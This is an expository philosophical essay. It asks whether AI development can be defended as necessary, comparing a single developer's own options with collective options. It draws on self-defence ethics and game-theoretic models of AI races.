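# Whose options count when AI development is defended as necessary: one developer's or everyone's together

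## The necessity condition and the list of options it needs

Some companies and governments building advanced artificial intelligence accept that it might cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. A common defence of building it is that others will do so anyway, so the world would be no safer if one developer held back, and perhaps less safe if the others are careless. Critics reply that all the developers could hold back together, which would be less dangerous. The two sides can agree on every fact about the technology and still disagree, because they compare building it with different lists of alternatives. Moral philosophers have studied this kind of comparison most closely in the ethics of self-defence, under the name of necessity.

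The *necessity condition* is the requirement that someone may impose a harm or a risk for a good end only if no morally less bad option would serve that end comparably well. Suppose a man attacks a woman with a knife, and she could stop him with either a blow to the head or a bullet. If the blow would work as well as the bullet, she may not shoot. One can accept this without sympathy for the attacker, because the bullet would do more harm than the blow and the extra harm would achieve nothing.

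### From a simple definition to a comparison of options

Stating the necessity condition precisely takes some work. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Seth Lazar (2012) starts from the ordinary meaning of the word, on which a harm is necessary to avert a threat if the defender cannot avert the threat without it. Because harm comes in degrees, he restates this as a comparison, on which the harm is necessary if the defender cannot avert the threat by inflicting less. By this test, shooting an attacker is unnecessary if a blow would stop him.

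A defender might be able to stop an attacker by shooting him in the arm or in the leg, with equal harm to him, but the shot at the leg might also hit a bystander. The defender should clearly aim at the arm, so a comparison of the options has to include harm to everyone. It also has to consider who is harmed. Jeff McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense* (2016), describes a victim who can either break her attacker's arm or stop him in a way that breaks a bystander's finger. A broken finger is the smaller injury, yet she ought to break the arm, because the attacker has made himself a fair target and the bystander has not. Lazar's defender therefore compares *morally weighted* harm, in which an injury to a bystander counts for more than the same injury to an attacker.

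The necessity condition is also harder to state when the options differ in their chances of success. Suppose that disarming the attacker would break his rib and has a 0.5 chance of saving the defender's life, while shooting him dead has a 0.9 chance. A rule that favours the least harmful option with some prospect of working would make her disarm him, even if the chance were only 0.1, and so gives her own life almost no weight. Lazar then tries the opposite priority: the defender may first maximise her chance of survival, within the limits of proportionality, and must choose the least harmful option only among those that do equally well. This rule is too generous to her, because if disarming has a 0.85 chance and shooting 0.9, she may kill a man to improve her chance by five percentage points. Loosening "equally well" to "about as well" only moves the cut-off, and the same kind of counterexample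 arises around the new one.

Lazar ends by giving up cut-offs altogether. The defender compares her options two at a time, and asks of each more harmful one whether the additional protection justifies the additional harm. He reduces an option to a pair of numbers, the weighted risk of harm inflicted and the weighted risk of harm averted. Set beside an option that scores [10, 10], an option that scores [15, 14] fails, since five more units of harm yield only four more units of protection. In symbols, if *h* is harm inflicted and *p* is harm averted, option A passes against a less harmful option B when

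*h*(A) − *h*(B) ≤ *p*(A) − *p*(B),

and A is necessary if it passes against every less harmful option there is. Nobody has such numbers in practice, as Lazar says himself. They only show the structure of the judgement.

McMahan, working independently, reached a similar view, which he calls the trade-off interpretation: the necessary option is the one with the morally best trade-off between harm prevented and harm caused. In one of his cases, ten culpable attackers are about to kill 100 innocent people. A rescuer can kill all ten attackers, with a 99 percent chance of saving the hundred, or can kill one attacker and, as a side effect, two bystanders, which is certain to save the hundred. The traditional rule, which considers only the options most likely to succeed, favours killing the bystanders. McMahan thinks the rescuer must spare them and accept the one percent risk. Several options can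 satisfy Lazar's condition at once, so a defender reluctant to kill may choose a weaker defence, while McMahan's comparisons end in a single best option or a tie. But both accept that a less effective alternative can defeat a claim of necessity, so an AI developer cannot prove that building is necessary merely by showing that restraint would serve its aim slightly less well.

### Proportionality, and what justifies harming the innocent

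*Proportionality* is a separate requirement, that the harm must not be too great for the good it secures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives the example of a woman who can prevent a slap only by killing the other person with a flamethrower, which would still be plainly wrong. On Lazar's full definition the two requirements overlap, because putting up with the slap is one of the options to compare. But we judge proportionality by comparing the act with inflicting no harm at all, even if that option is unavailable. Because necessity depends only on a comparison with the options actually available, we have to know what those are before we can judge it.

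Some objections to AI development are really about proportionality. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of what international law obliges states to do about AI, applies the proportionality test to the right to life. It concludes that no legitimate aim, whether medical research or national defence, could justify development if it led humanity to lose control of the technology and die out. This is hard to dispute as a judgement on that outcome. But a developer imposes a *chance* of the outcome, and may claim to be reducing a larger chance of it from another source. The conclusion about extinction does not establish how those two chances compare.

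How much harm is proportionate depends on who suffers it, and the ethics of self-defence has two kinds of justification. The knife attacker has no right, in the circumstances, against the blow that stops him. He is *liable* to the harm, and the justification for it is called a *liability justification*. A *lesser-evil justification* covers harm to people who have forfeited nothing, on the ground that it prevents a much greater harm. The standard example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side-track, where it will kill one workman. Because the workman keeps his right not to be killed, a slight surplus of benefit over harm would not justify killing him, and many people think that those harmed in this way have a claim to compensation. *Justifying Harm* (Rodin 2011) treats both justifications as forms of proportionality that draw on the same underlying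 considerations but work under different conditions. McMahan speaks of *narrow* proportionality for harm to the liable and *wide* proportionality for harm to everyone else.

A defence of dangerous AI development has to be a lesser-evil defence. A reckless rival might conceivably be liable to some harm, but almost none of the billions of people whom a failed AI system could kill have threatened anyone, and hardly any have agreed to the risk. The developer therefore has to meet the more demanding standard, under which the harm prevented must substantially exceed the harm imposed. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), which discusses harm to emulated human minds rather than catastrophic risk, recommends scepticism towards lesser-evil arguments by default, because people have often committed atrocities against outsiders in the name of some group's interests.

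The workman on the side-track gains nothing from the rescue of the five, but a careful developer that really does lower the overall risk of catastrophe protects the same people it endangers. McMahan considers a rescuer who prevents a great harm to one group but unavoidably causes a smaller harm, either to members of that group or to outsiders. He thinks the victims are wronged in both cases, but that outsiders are wronged more, because every member of the protected group could see the action as taken for her sake. The people the developer endangers therefore have a weaker complaint than the workman, but they still have one, and it is weaker only if the developer does lower the risk.

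### Building AI as a form of defence

A developer who presents building a dangerous machine as defence has to name some other danger that the machine would reduce, because building it seems at first to create a threat rather than avert one.

A developer that defends its work as necessary may point to a more reckless builder. If a careless company or a hostile state would otherwise build advanced AI first, a careful developer that does so earlier might lower the total risk, even though its own system carries some. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) draws a parallel with US researchers who worked on the atomic bomb knowing that Nazi Germany was pursuing one. (The paper does not regard the bomb itself as comparable to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual task, and expects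 great benefits from such AI.) The developer may instead name dangers that would exist without AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, and argue that a capable AI system would help humanity survive them.

The critics' proposal that everyone hold back affects the two arguments differently. If no one builds advanced AI, the danger from the reckless builder disappears along with the danger from the careful one. The danger of a pandemic remains, and the world would have to address it by other means. General restraint might therefore fully achieve the first argument's aim but only part of the second's, which under Lazar's comparison leaves a trade-off to assess.

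The description of the aim can also settle in advance whether building counts as necessary. Only building can serve the aim "that our system comes first", whereas restraint might serve the aim "that humanity avoids a catastrophe" just as well or better. Philosophers have usually assumed that necessity concerns the means of saving particular victims from a particular threat, but the encyclopedia reports a recent challenge that uses a case from the philosopher Helen Frowe. Two trolleys are each heading for five people, and a bystander has time to divert only one. Diverting the first would kill a workman, while the second can be sent onto an empty track. It seems wrong to divert the first, even though nothing else would save *those* five, because the bystander could save the other five without killing anyone. If that is right, a developer cannot make building necessary just by describing its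 aim narrowly.

### The test with its missing term

An act A is necessary for an aim G, relative to an option set O, if no member of O serves G comparably well at lower moral cost. The *option set* is the list of alternatives with which one compares the act. People usually leave O unstated, which causes little confusion when there is one victim and one attacker, because O is whatever the victim can do. The encyclopedia gives the example of a karate chop that would harmlessly knock the attacker out, which is not an option for a victim who has never learned karate.

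Once several people can act, leaving O out causes confusion. Lazar imagines three defenders, each facing a separate attacker. Acting alone, each can survive only by killing his attacker, but together they could subdue all three without killing anyone. Whether the killings are necessary depends on whether "subdue them together" belongs on the list. Since an act has to pass against every option in O, adding options can make a necessary act unnecessary but can never make an unnecessary act necessary, provided one counts harms and benefits the same way throughout.

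For AI development there are two main ways to fill in O:

- The *agent-relative option set* contains the acts open to one developer or state, given what it expects others to do. These are its *own options*.
- The *collective option set* contains the combinations of acts that several agents, or all of humanity, could perform together. Collective restraint is one of them: all the relevant developers refrain from building a dangerous system, or build it more slowly and carefully.

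Besides building or not building, a developer can slow down, share its safety research, lobby for regulation or propose a treaty, but it cannot by itself make the others do what the treaty would require. Lazar says much the same of his three defenders. Subduing the attackers together is not an option for any one of them, though each can ask the others to coordinate and then do his part if they agree. Judging necessity at the collective level changes the list of options, and it also requires adding up the harms that the whole group inflicts and averts and deciding what counts as the group's evidence, a question Lazar leaves open. Linda Eggert's *Necessity and Other-Defence* (2024) defends a third possibility, target-centred necessity, which counts the options of every agent able to avert the same threat.

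A developer that judges necessity by its own options takes its rivals' conduct as given, and the rivals may be reasoning the same way. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* argues that this reasoning is perverse when companies would mistreat emulated minds for fear of falling behind. Companies that all act on this fear create the competition they are afraid of, and they would have less reason for the fear if they all ignored it. When two AI developers each expect the other to build, building can count as necessary given each developer's own options but unnecessary given the options they have together.

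"Agent-relative" here describes a list of options. In moral theory it more often describes reasons, such as a parent's special reason to save her own child before a stranger's. A developer could judge itself by its own options without any such reason and still give every human life equal weight.

A developer may be mistaken about what its rivals will do. A judgement of necessity is *fact-relative* if it depends on how things actually are, and *evidence-relative* if it depends on what the agent has reason to believe. If a defender shoots her attacker with no way of knowing that a hidden button would have raised a barrier between them, the harm is unnecessary in the fact-relative sense but necessary in the evidence-relative sense. Lazar builds the evidence-relative sense into his definition because almost every real attack could be stopped by some less lethal means that the defender has no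 way of finding, so a fact-relative rule would forbid nearly all lethal defence. Likewise, the claim that others will build AI anyway can support a developer's defence even if it turns out to be false, so long as the developer had good evidence for it at the time.

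## When the two lists of options give opposite verdicts

Suppose two developers could each build an advanced AI system. Both want only to keep the total risk of catastrophe low, and they agree on what that risk would be in each case. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Total risk of catastrophe | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer builds** | 20% | 25% |
| **Developer holds back** | 25% | 5% |

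The 5% risk that remains when both developers hold back comes from dangers that exist without advanced AI. The risk is highest when only one developer builds, because nobody is then in a position to check it. A second developer would have the expertise to notice if the first one's system was going wrong, and might have its own system to limit the damage. The assumption that a second developer lowers the risk is open to doubt, since rivals also make each other hurry, and much of the argument depends on it.

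If a developer is certain that its rival will build, it can either build too, which leaves a risk of 20%, or hold back, which leaves 25%. Building therefore passes the necessity test when judged by that developer's own options. The collective options include every cell of the table, and one of them has a risk of only 5%, so building by both fails the test. Each developer can then truthfully call its own work necessary, even though together they run four times the risk they need to.

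Write *R*₂ for the risk if both build, *R*₁ for the risk if only one does and *R*₀ for the risk if neither does. When each developer expects the other to build, the two tests give opposite verdicts if

*R*₀ < *R*₂ < *R*₁.

Restraint by one developer would raise the risk, as developers usually claim, but restraint by all of them would lower it, as their critics claim.

Building can pass the necessity test and still be disproportionate. Suppose the developer's own system accounts for 8 of the 20 points of risk, and the other 12 come from elsewhere. If the developer had held back, 25 points would have come from elsewhere. Building therefore prevents 13 points of risk by imposing 8. People could reasonably disagree about whether that difference is large enough for a lesser-evil justification.

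### Changing one number at a time

The next table keeps the risk at 20% if both build and assumes throughout that the rival will build.

| Case | Only one builds | Neither builds | Building, judged by own options | Building, judged by collective options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 25% | 5% | Passes | Fails |
| Restraint by one lowers the risk | 18% | 5% | Fails | Fails |
| Other dangers are greater | 25% | 22% | Passes | Passes |
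| Other dangers are greater, and slow joint development would leave 8% | 25% | 22% | Passes | Fails |

Restraint by one developer might lower the risk to 18% because a rival with no close competitor can take its time, and because the developer that holds back can do safety research that the rival also uses. Grace (2022) gives a small model of this in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. The rival puts all its effort into speed, and half of a developer's safety work carries over to the rival's system. A developer that neglects safety has an even chance of finishing first, while one that works only on safety has no chance. Even if an unaligned system has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the developer does best to work only on safety, because it can bring the rival halfway to full safety. Grace says that her models are flawed, and the answer changes with the numbers, but the example shows that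 racing is not always the best reply to a rival that races.

In the third case, the world without advanced AI is more dangerous, and the AI systems would help prevent pandemics and wars. The risk is 22% if neither developer builds and 20% if both do, so building by both passes even the collective test. But if one developer holds back, the other does better to hold back too, because building alone raises the risk to 25%. Both might therefore hold back, even though building together would be safer. A developer that considers only its own options can thus show too much restraint as well as too little.

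Adding slow joint development, at 8%, to the collective options reverses the collective verdict, even with the other figures unchanged. The two developers could carefully build one system together and get most of its protection against other dangers with much less risk from the system itself. Neither can do this alone, so the developer's own options do not change. A developer cannot answer the collective objection just by showing that a world without advanced AI would be dangerous, because giving up the technology is only one of the collective options.

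### Coordination problem or prisoner's dilemma

If the rival holds back in the original example, the risk is 25% if the developer builds alone and 5% if it also holds back, so restraint is the safer of the developer's own options too. Whether the two lists give opposite verdicts therefore depends on what the developer expects the rival to do. Let *p* be the probability that the rival builds, whatever the developer does. The expected risk, in percent, is 20*p* + 25(1 − *p*) if the developer builds and 25*p* + 5(1 − *p*) if it holds back. Building is safer only when *p* is above 0.8, and this threshold is higher if the developer's restraint might lead the rival to hold back as well.

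A rival's present haste is some evidence about *p*, but weaker evidence than it looks. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes people who are racing from incentives that reward racing. She compares AI developers to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. Seeing other cities do this does not show that the horse holds treasure. A rival that has misjudged its interests might stop if someone convinced it of the mistake, but a rival with good selfish reasons to build would not.

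Game theorists call a situation like the original example a *coordination problem*. It has two stable outcomes: both developers build, or both hold back. Both prefer the second, but each wants to do whatever the other does, and neither can improve on either outcome by changing course alone. Donald Regan's two-agent case in moral philosophy has the same structure. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, by contrast, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Mutual restraint is then unstable even if each developer is sure that the other will hold back at first.

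Developers who want only to lower the total risk, and who agree about its size, cannot be in a prisoner's dilemma. Building would have to be the better choice for each developer whatever the other did, so the first to build would have to lower the risk and the second would have to lower it further. The risk would then be lower if both built than if neither did, whereas a prisoner's dilemma requires the opposite.

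A prisoner's dilemma requires conflicting aims. Suppose each developer is a state that wants to be the only one with advanced AI and fears being the only one without it. Each counts sole possession as a gain worth 30 points of catastrophe risk, and the rival's sole possession as an equal loss. If the rival builds, building counts as 20 and holding back as 55. If the rival holds back, building counts as −5 and holding back as 5. Building is better either way, though both states would still prefer that both hold back (5) than that both build (20). If sole possession were worth only 10 points, building alone would count as 15 against 5 for holding back, and the states would again face a coordination problem. With these figures, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma once sole possession is worth more than 20 points. Governments may well care about national advantage this much. *Superintelligence and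 the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that fear of lagging behind a rival could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

Having different aims does not guarantee a prisoner's dilemma, because the risk of a shared catastrophe can outweigh the prize. In one of Grace's games, building costs 1 unit and brings a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which everyone loses 10. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, a sole builder takes 10 from the other player. A player's expected payoff is −1 for building alone, −10 for being the only one not to build, −6 if both build, and 0 if neither does. Both players are purely selfish, but each does best by building only if the other builds.

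*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates where the change occurs in a similar model. If the rival pauses, building alone is better than pausing only when the chance of winning times the value of winning exceeds the chance of doom times its badness. When doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to make mutual restraint stable. When doom is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The calculation assigns a value of zero to a world in which nobody builds. If that world is dangerous, as in the 22% case, the chance of doom must be higher for restraint to be stable.

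Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, give a comparable condition for two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. Let *A* be the payoff to the country that gets there first, *B* the payoff to the other, *x* the chance that a country at the normal pace beats an accelerating one, and *c* the cost that both bear if either accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

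(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game when *c* is the larger. If *x* is 0.2, for instance, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. With a prize gap of 10 units that gain is worth 3 units, so any shared cost above 3 makes mutual caution stable. It does not make mutual caution certain. A country in this model still wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to, which is why the report puts so much weight on verification. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma.

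### When one developer is safer than the other

In the original example, both developers pass their own tests even when they agree on the figures, because each is a check on the other. In an article for Time, Grace reports the more familiar defence that a safer lab's pause could leave a more reckless one in the lead. If everyone agrees on the estimates, only one of two rivals can truthfully say this.

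Suppose the risk is 10% if only the careful developer builds, 30% if only the careless one does, 20% if both do and 5% if neither does. If the careful developer expects the careless one to build, it may build too, because that lowers the risk from 30% to 20%. If the careless developer expects the careful one to build, it must hold back, because building would raise the risk from 10% to 20%. These verdicts hold as long as the risk when both build is between 10% and 30%. If the race makes both cut corners and pushes that risk to 35%, even the careful developer fails its own test, because building would raise the risk from 30% to 35%.

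When two rival developers each claim to be lowering the risk by being the safer one, they disagree about something. Each may estimate that the other is more reckless. In that case at least one of them is mistaken, although each could be justified relative to its own evidence if they had different information. A developer that knows its rival makes the same claim on similar evidence has some reason to doubt its own claim.

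Two rival governments may instead disagree about what counts as the harm. If each includes domination by the other in the catastrophe to be averted, each can find its own AI development necessary by its own test, even if they agree on every probability. Safety research could not settle this disagreement, because the governments want different outcomes.

### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presented the first well-known formal model of the AI race. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When *µ* is large, capability mostly decides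 the race, so a team gains little by lowering its safety.

A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the teams' *enmity*. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In the simplest version no team knows any capabilities, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, it gains a little in the chance of winning, in proportion to 1/*µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if it wins, which it does with probability 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. Gain and cost balance at

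*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that fraction exceeds 1. With two teams and *µ* = 1, the probability of disaster is 50% at full enmity, a third at *e* = 0.75 and zero at *e* = 0.5. Five teams at full enmity raise it to 80%.

In this model someone always builds AI, so restraint can only mean building more carefully. The collective options include full precautions by every team, which would reduce the risk to zero and keep each team's chance of winning equal. At full enmity this arrangement is unstable, because a team could raise its expected payoff, though not safety, by slightly reducing its precautions. If only one of the two teams at 50% switched to full precautions, the probability of disaster would fall to about 44% and that team's expected payoff would fall by half. A team would still switch if it cared only about avoiding disaster.

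The risk depends on what the teams know. At full enmity with two teams and *µ* = 2, the formulas give no risk when nobody knows any capabilities, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when every team knows them all. Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that knowledge of capabilities is dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) qualify this with a later model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. States that learn about their rivals may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and drastically cut safety, and risk is often lower when information is public.

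In the version where each team knows only its own capability, taking full precautions can also increase the risk. Suppose there are two fully hostile teams, *µ* = 1, and one team has the highest possible capability. In equilibrium, that team sets its safety at 0.5, always wins and causes a disaster half the time. If it took full precautions, it would always lose to a weaker team, and because weaker teams in this model cut more corners, the average risk would rise to 75%. The careful developer's defence would therefore hold if full precautions were the strong team's only alternative. But the team could also raise its safety to about 0.67, which would let the rival win a third of the time and reduce the total risk to about 42%. Because the team has this option, racing at 0.5 fails the test based on its own options as well as the collective one.

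### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a purely self-interested state would stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically relevant work. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until there is wide agreement that it is safe.

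Two states each choose to race or to pause. A pause is temporary and maximises safety, so a pausing state can still win later. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if a racing state wins, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if a pausing state wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Unlike Armstrong and his co-authors' model, this model lets a catastrophe be much worse than losing to a rival. A state's chance of winning depends on how far ahead it is, whether it races, and a term for technological uncertainty that makes small leads less decisive.

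Consider two equally matched states with the largest possible winner's advantage (*W* = 1) and low uncertainty (0.1). A racing state beats a pausing one about 82% of the time. The paper's formulas then give two thresholds for *C*:

- Below about 1.6, each state does best to race whatever the other does. Both would prefer a mutual pause, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each does best to match the other. The paper calls this the world of Trust.
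- Above about 8.9, each does best to pause even if the other races.

A smaller prize favours pausing. At *W* = 0.7 the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty has a stronger effect on the upper threshold, which drops to about 2.2, because racing then gives less of an advantage. If one state has a clear lead, it may pause while the laggard races to overtake it, which the paper calls Subversion. Whether a laggard would do so may depend on hostility. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, a laggard facing a moderately adversarial competitor does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

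Roussel and his co-authors argue that losing control has come to seem worse, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These are good evidence of worry, but the thresholds concern how bad a catastrophe seems *relative to* the value of winning, which may have risen too. They themselves say that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

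*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier result. In its model, the loss from a catastrophe enters every player's payoff identically and cancels out of the decision to wait or deploy, so even an enormous loss deters no one. The loss does not cancel in the moratorium model, because a state that pauses lowers the probability of catastrophe. That probability is 15% if both states race, about 12% if one of two equal states pauses, and zero if both pause. With no winner's advantage (*W* = 0), racing would never benefit a state.

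A state in the moratorium model therefore never races to make the world safer. In the RAND model, and in Grace's game with a 50% chance of doom, restraint by one side does not change the risk. These models can explain why states that want to win would race, but they do not support a developer's claim that it must build to reduce the danger. That developer needs evidence that a lone winner would be more dangerous than two rivals who check each other, or that it is the more careful builder and will remain so under competitive pressure.

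## The case for judging a developer by its own options

A developer that calls its work necessary because others will build anyway is judging itself by its own options. The case for doing so rests on three premises:

1. The purpose of the necessity condition is to help an agent decide what to do.
2. An agent can choose only among its own acts.
3. What others will do is part of the circumstances in which the agent chooses.

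If these claims are true, a developer should compare building AI with the other things it could do itself, given what its rivals will probably do. No single developer can make everyone hold back, so that option is not part of the comparison.

The two-developer example shows why this view is attractive. If one developer holds back, it raises the risk from 20% to 25% by following a plan that nobody else is following.

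### Testing the premises

The claim that necessity is a guide to choice fits Lazar's evidence-relative definition, since a defender cannot consider a hidden button she has no way of knowing about. But legislatures also make choices about AI, and a legislature has wider options than any company because it can stop every company in its jurisdiction at once. Even if a company is right that stopping alone would make nobody safer, the legislature may be right to stop it along with its rivals. The company's defence of its own conduct is therefore not an argument against regulation.

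The premise that an agent can choose only among its own acts seems beyond dispute when the agent is one person, but it does not settle how large an agent can be. An AI developer is a group of people, and each of its engineers could say that the company will build the system with or without them. We still count stopping as an option for the company because it has a way of making decisions as a body. Two companies, or two states, could set up a way of making some decisions jointly, and stopping together would then be an option for the pair in much the same sense.

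Ordinary self-defence supports the remaining premise, that other people's conduct is part of the circumstances. A victim may plan on the assumption that her attacker will keep coming, even though he could stop. Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, gives a more general argument. He considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons and admits that it would be better if nobody did such work. The answer to the objection "What if everyone did that?" depends on how one describes what the scientist is doing. David Lyons had argued that a full description must include whatever affects the consequences. We should then ask what would happen if every qualified biologist accepted such a job *when someone equally qualified would otherwise take it*. Nothing would change, just as nothing changes when the scientist alone accepts.

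Other philosophers tried to rescue the question by limiting how much of other people's behaviour the description may include. Glover replies that the behaviour they leave out still affects what happens. A state in a nuclear stand-off that ignores how other states will react may conclude that it ought to disarm, and if it disarms alone, the others may destroy it. Glover grants that this would be noble, but he thinks its consequences cannot justify it. His reply will persuade people who judge acts by their results, as most parties to the argument about catastrophic AI risk do when they compare probabilities.

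Judging by its own options does not entitle a developer to treat its rival's conduct as fixed. Glover describes *spirals*, in which the number of people who do something influences whether others do it. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and then fewer still buy it. AI development could work in the same way. Suppose the rival in the two-developer example has a 90% chance of building whatever the developer does. The expected risk is then 20.5% if the developer builds and 23% if it holds back, so building is safer. Now suppose that the developer's restraint would lower the rival's chance of building to 70%. The expected risk from holding back falls to 19%, which makes restraint safer even though the rival would probably still build. The developer therefore needs two forecasts of its rival's behaviour, one for each choice it might make.

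### "If I don't, someone else will"

Glover's scientist defends himself by saying, truthfully, that if he doesn't do the work, someone else will. Glover observes that if this defense works, it is hard to think of a wrong it would not excuse. Somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or as a torturer for a brutal police force.

This excuse is much weaker than the claim of necessity, though people often treat the two as the same argument. At most it shows that building adds no harm. Suppose that one AI system will exist whatever the developer does, and that it will be equally dangerous whoever builds it. Holding back then leaves the world as safe as building would, and the developer avoids being the one who endangers everybody. Building is therefore unnecessary, because restraint serves the aim equally well and is less morally objectionable. To pass the test, the developer has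 to show that building would make things better than holding back would.

A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would not think the developer had done wrong in this case, because the results are the same either way. Glover leans towards this view, which is why he takes the excuse seriously. But the claim that an act does no harm on balance is weaker than the claim that it was necessary to prevent harm.

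Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism* (1973), describes a case that comes closer to necessity. George is a chemist with small children and no job, and the strain is harming his family. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. George's refusal would therefore make the outcome worse. If he has no better option, taking the job could be necessary to slow the research down.

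The laboratory has only one vacancy, so George keeps the other man out by taking the job. An AI developer usually has no such effect, because a careless company can carry on after a careful one builds an advanced system, and the world then has two. The careful company has to show that its presence reduces the risk from its rival by more than its own system adds. In the illustrative figures, its system adds 8 points of risk and reduces the risk from elsewhere by 13. If that reduction were only 6 points, the company would be making the world more dangerous, even if it were far more careful than its rival.

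George also has more than two options, and Glover lists several things that a scientist in his position might overlook. If he refuses, he might find more useful research to do. Refusing on moral grounds may slightly change what his colleagues think of weapons work, whereas if he took the job, the rejected applicants would only complain about the shortage of posts. Refusing would also let him campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he will have to deceive people constantly, and may find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life. Glover concedes that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still do more good by accepting.

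Williams gives little weight to the example George would set. According to Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"*, a precedent matters only if other people are likely to face the same sort of choice, and George's situation is relatively private. A leading AI developer has rivals that face almost the same choice and watch what it does, so the side effects Glover lists count for more in its case than in George's.

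### When everyone passes the test

The main objection to judging developers by their own options is that they may all pass the test while together running a risk that none of them needed to run, as happens in the two-developer example.

The test also covers small contributions to a large harm, as an example from Glover shows. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they have qualms, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit tells himself that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover's answer, the *principle of divisibility*, is to count each tiny harm as a fraction of the noticeable harm to which it contributes. Each bandit has still taken 100 beans, and he fails the test by his own options because the village would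 have had those beans if he had stayed at home. The two developers are in a different position because each lowers the total risk by building, given that the other builds.

A defender of the test can reply that a justified act may belong to an unjustified pattern. When people in the front rows stand up at a football match, those behind them have to stand to see the game. Each of them has a good reason to stand, but everyone would be more comfortable if they all sat down. These judgements are consistent because whether one person should stand when those in front are standing is a different question from whether everyone should be standing. Similarly, a developer may be justified in building while its rival builds, although it would be better if neither did. That second judgement still gives a legislature a reason to intervene and the developers a reason to look for an agreement.

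The reply is coherent, but it can mean that no one is to blame for a serious and avoidable danger. It is also less comfortable for developers than it first appears. In the original example, each developer has a reason to build only because it expects the other to. If a developer's sole aim is to reduce the risk, it should be eager to stop once it can be confident that its rival will stop too. A developer that turned down a reliable agreement for both to stop would give others good reason to think it had another aim, such as winning.

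### Why passing is not yet permission

Even if building is safer than every other option a developer has, the developer may not be entitled to build. Many people believe that it is worse to create a risk than to fail to stop a risk someone else creates. If the developer builds and its system causes a catastrophe, it will have done the harm itself rather than failed to stop a rival from doing it.

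Williams's objection to utilitarianism is partly about this difference. Utilitarians accept what he calls *negative responsibility*, the view that people are as responsible for the outcomes they knowingly fail to prevent as for those they bring about. According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), his complaint is that this makes us responsible for too much, including what other people do. On a strict version of the doctrine, a developer that holds back is responsible for all 25 points of risk from its rival.

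One can express the disagreement in numbers by giving extra weight to risks that the developer creates. Building creates 8 points of risk and prevents 13. Building is the better option if a created risk counts the same as a risk one fails to prevent, but if it counts twice as much, the 8 points weigh as much as 16 and the developer should hold back. The answer changes at a weight of about 1.6. Lazar would include such a weight in the necessity test, while others would apply it afterwards, as part of proportionality. On either approach, a developer needs more than a small reduction in total risk to justify building.

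Glover doubts the distinction deserves this much weight. He discusses a line from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture: let the lie come into the world and even dominate it, but not through me. Glover thinks people who live by this principle may avoid doing wrong themselves in a way that leaves others worse off. He recalls the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whose one good deed was to give a beggar an onion. An angel uses the onion to pull her out of a lake of fire. When other sinners cling to her, she kicks them away because the onion is hers, and the onion breaks. Glover also argues that we can admire people for refusing to take part in an evil and still think they chose wrongly.

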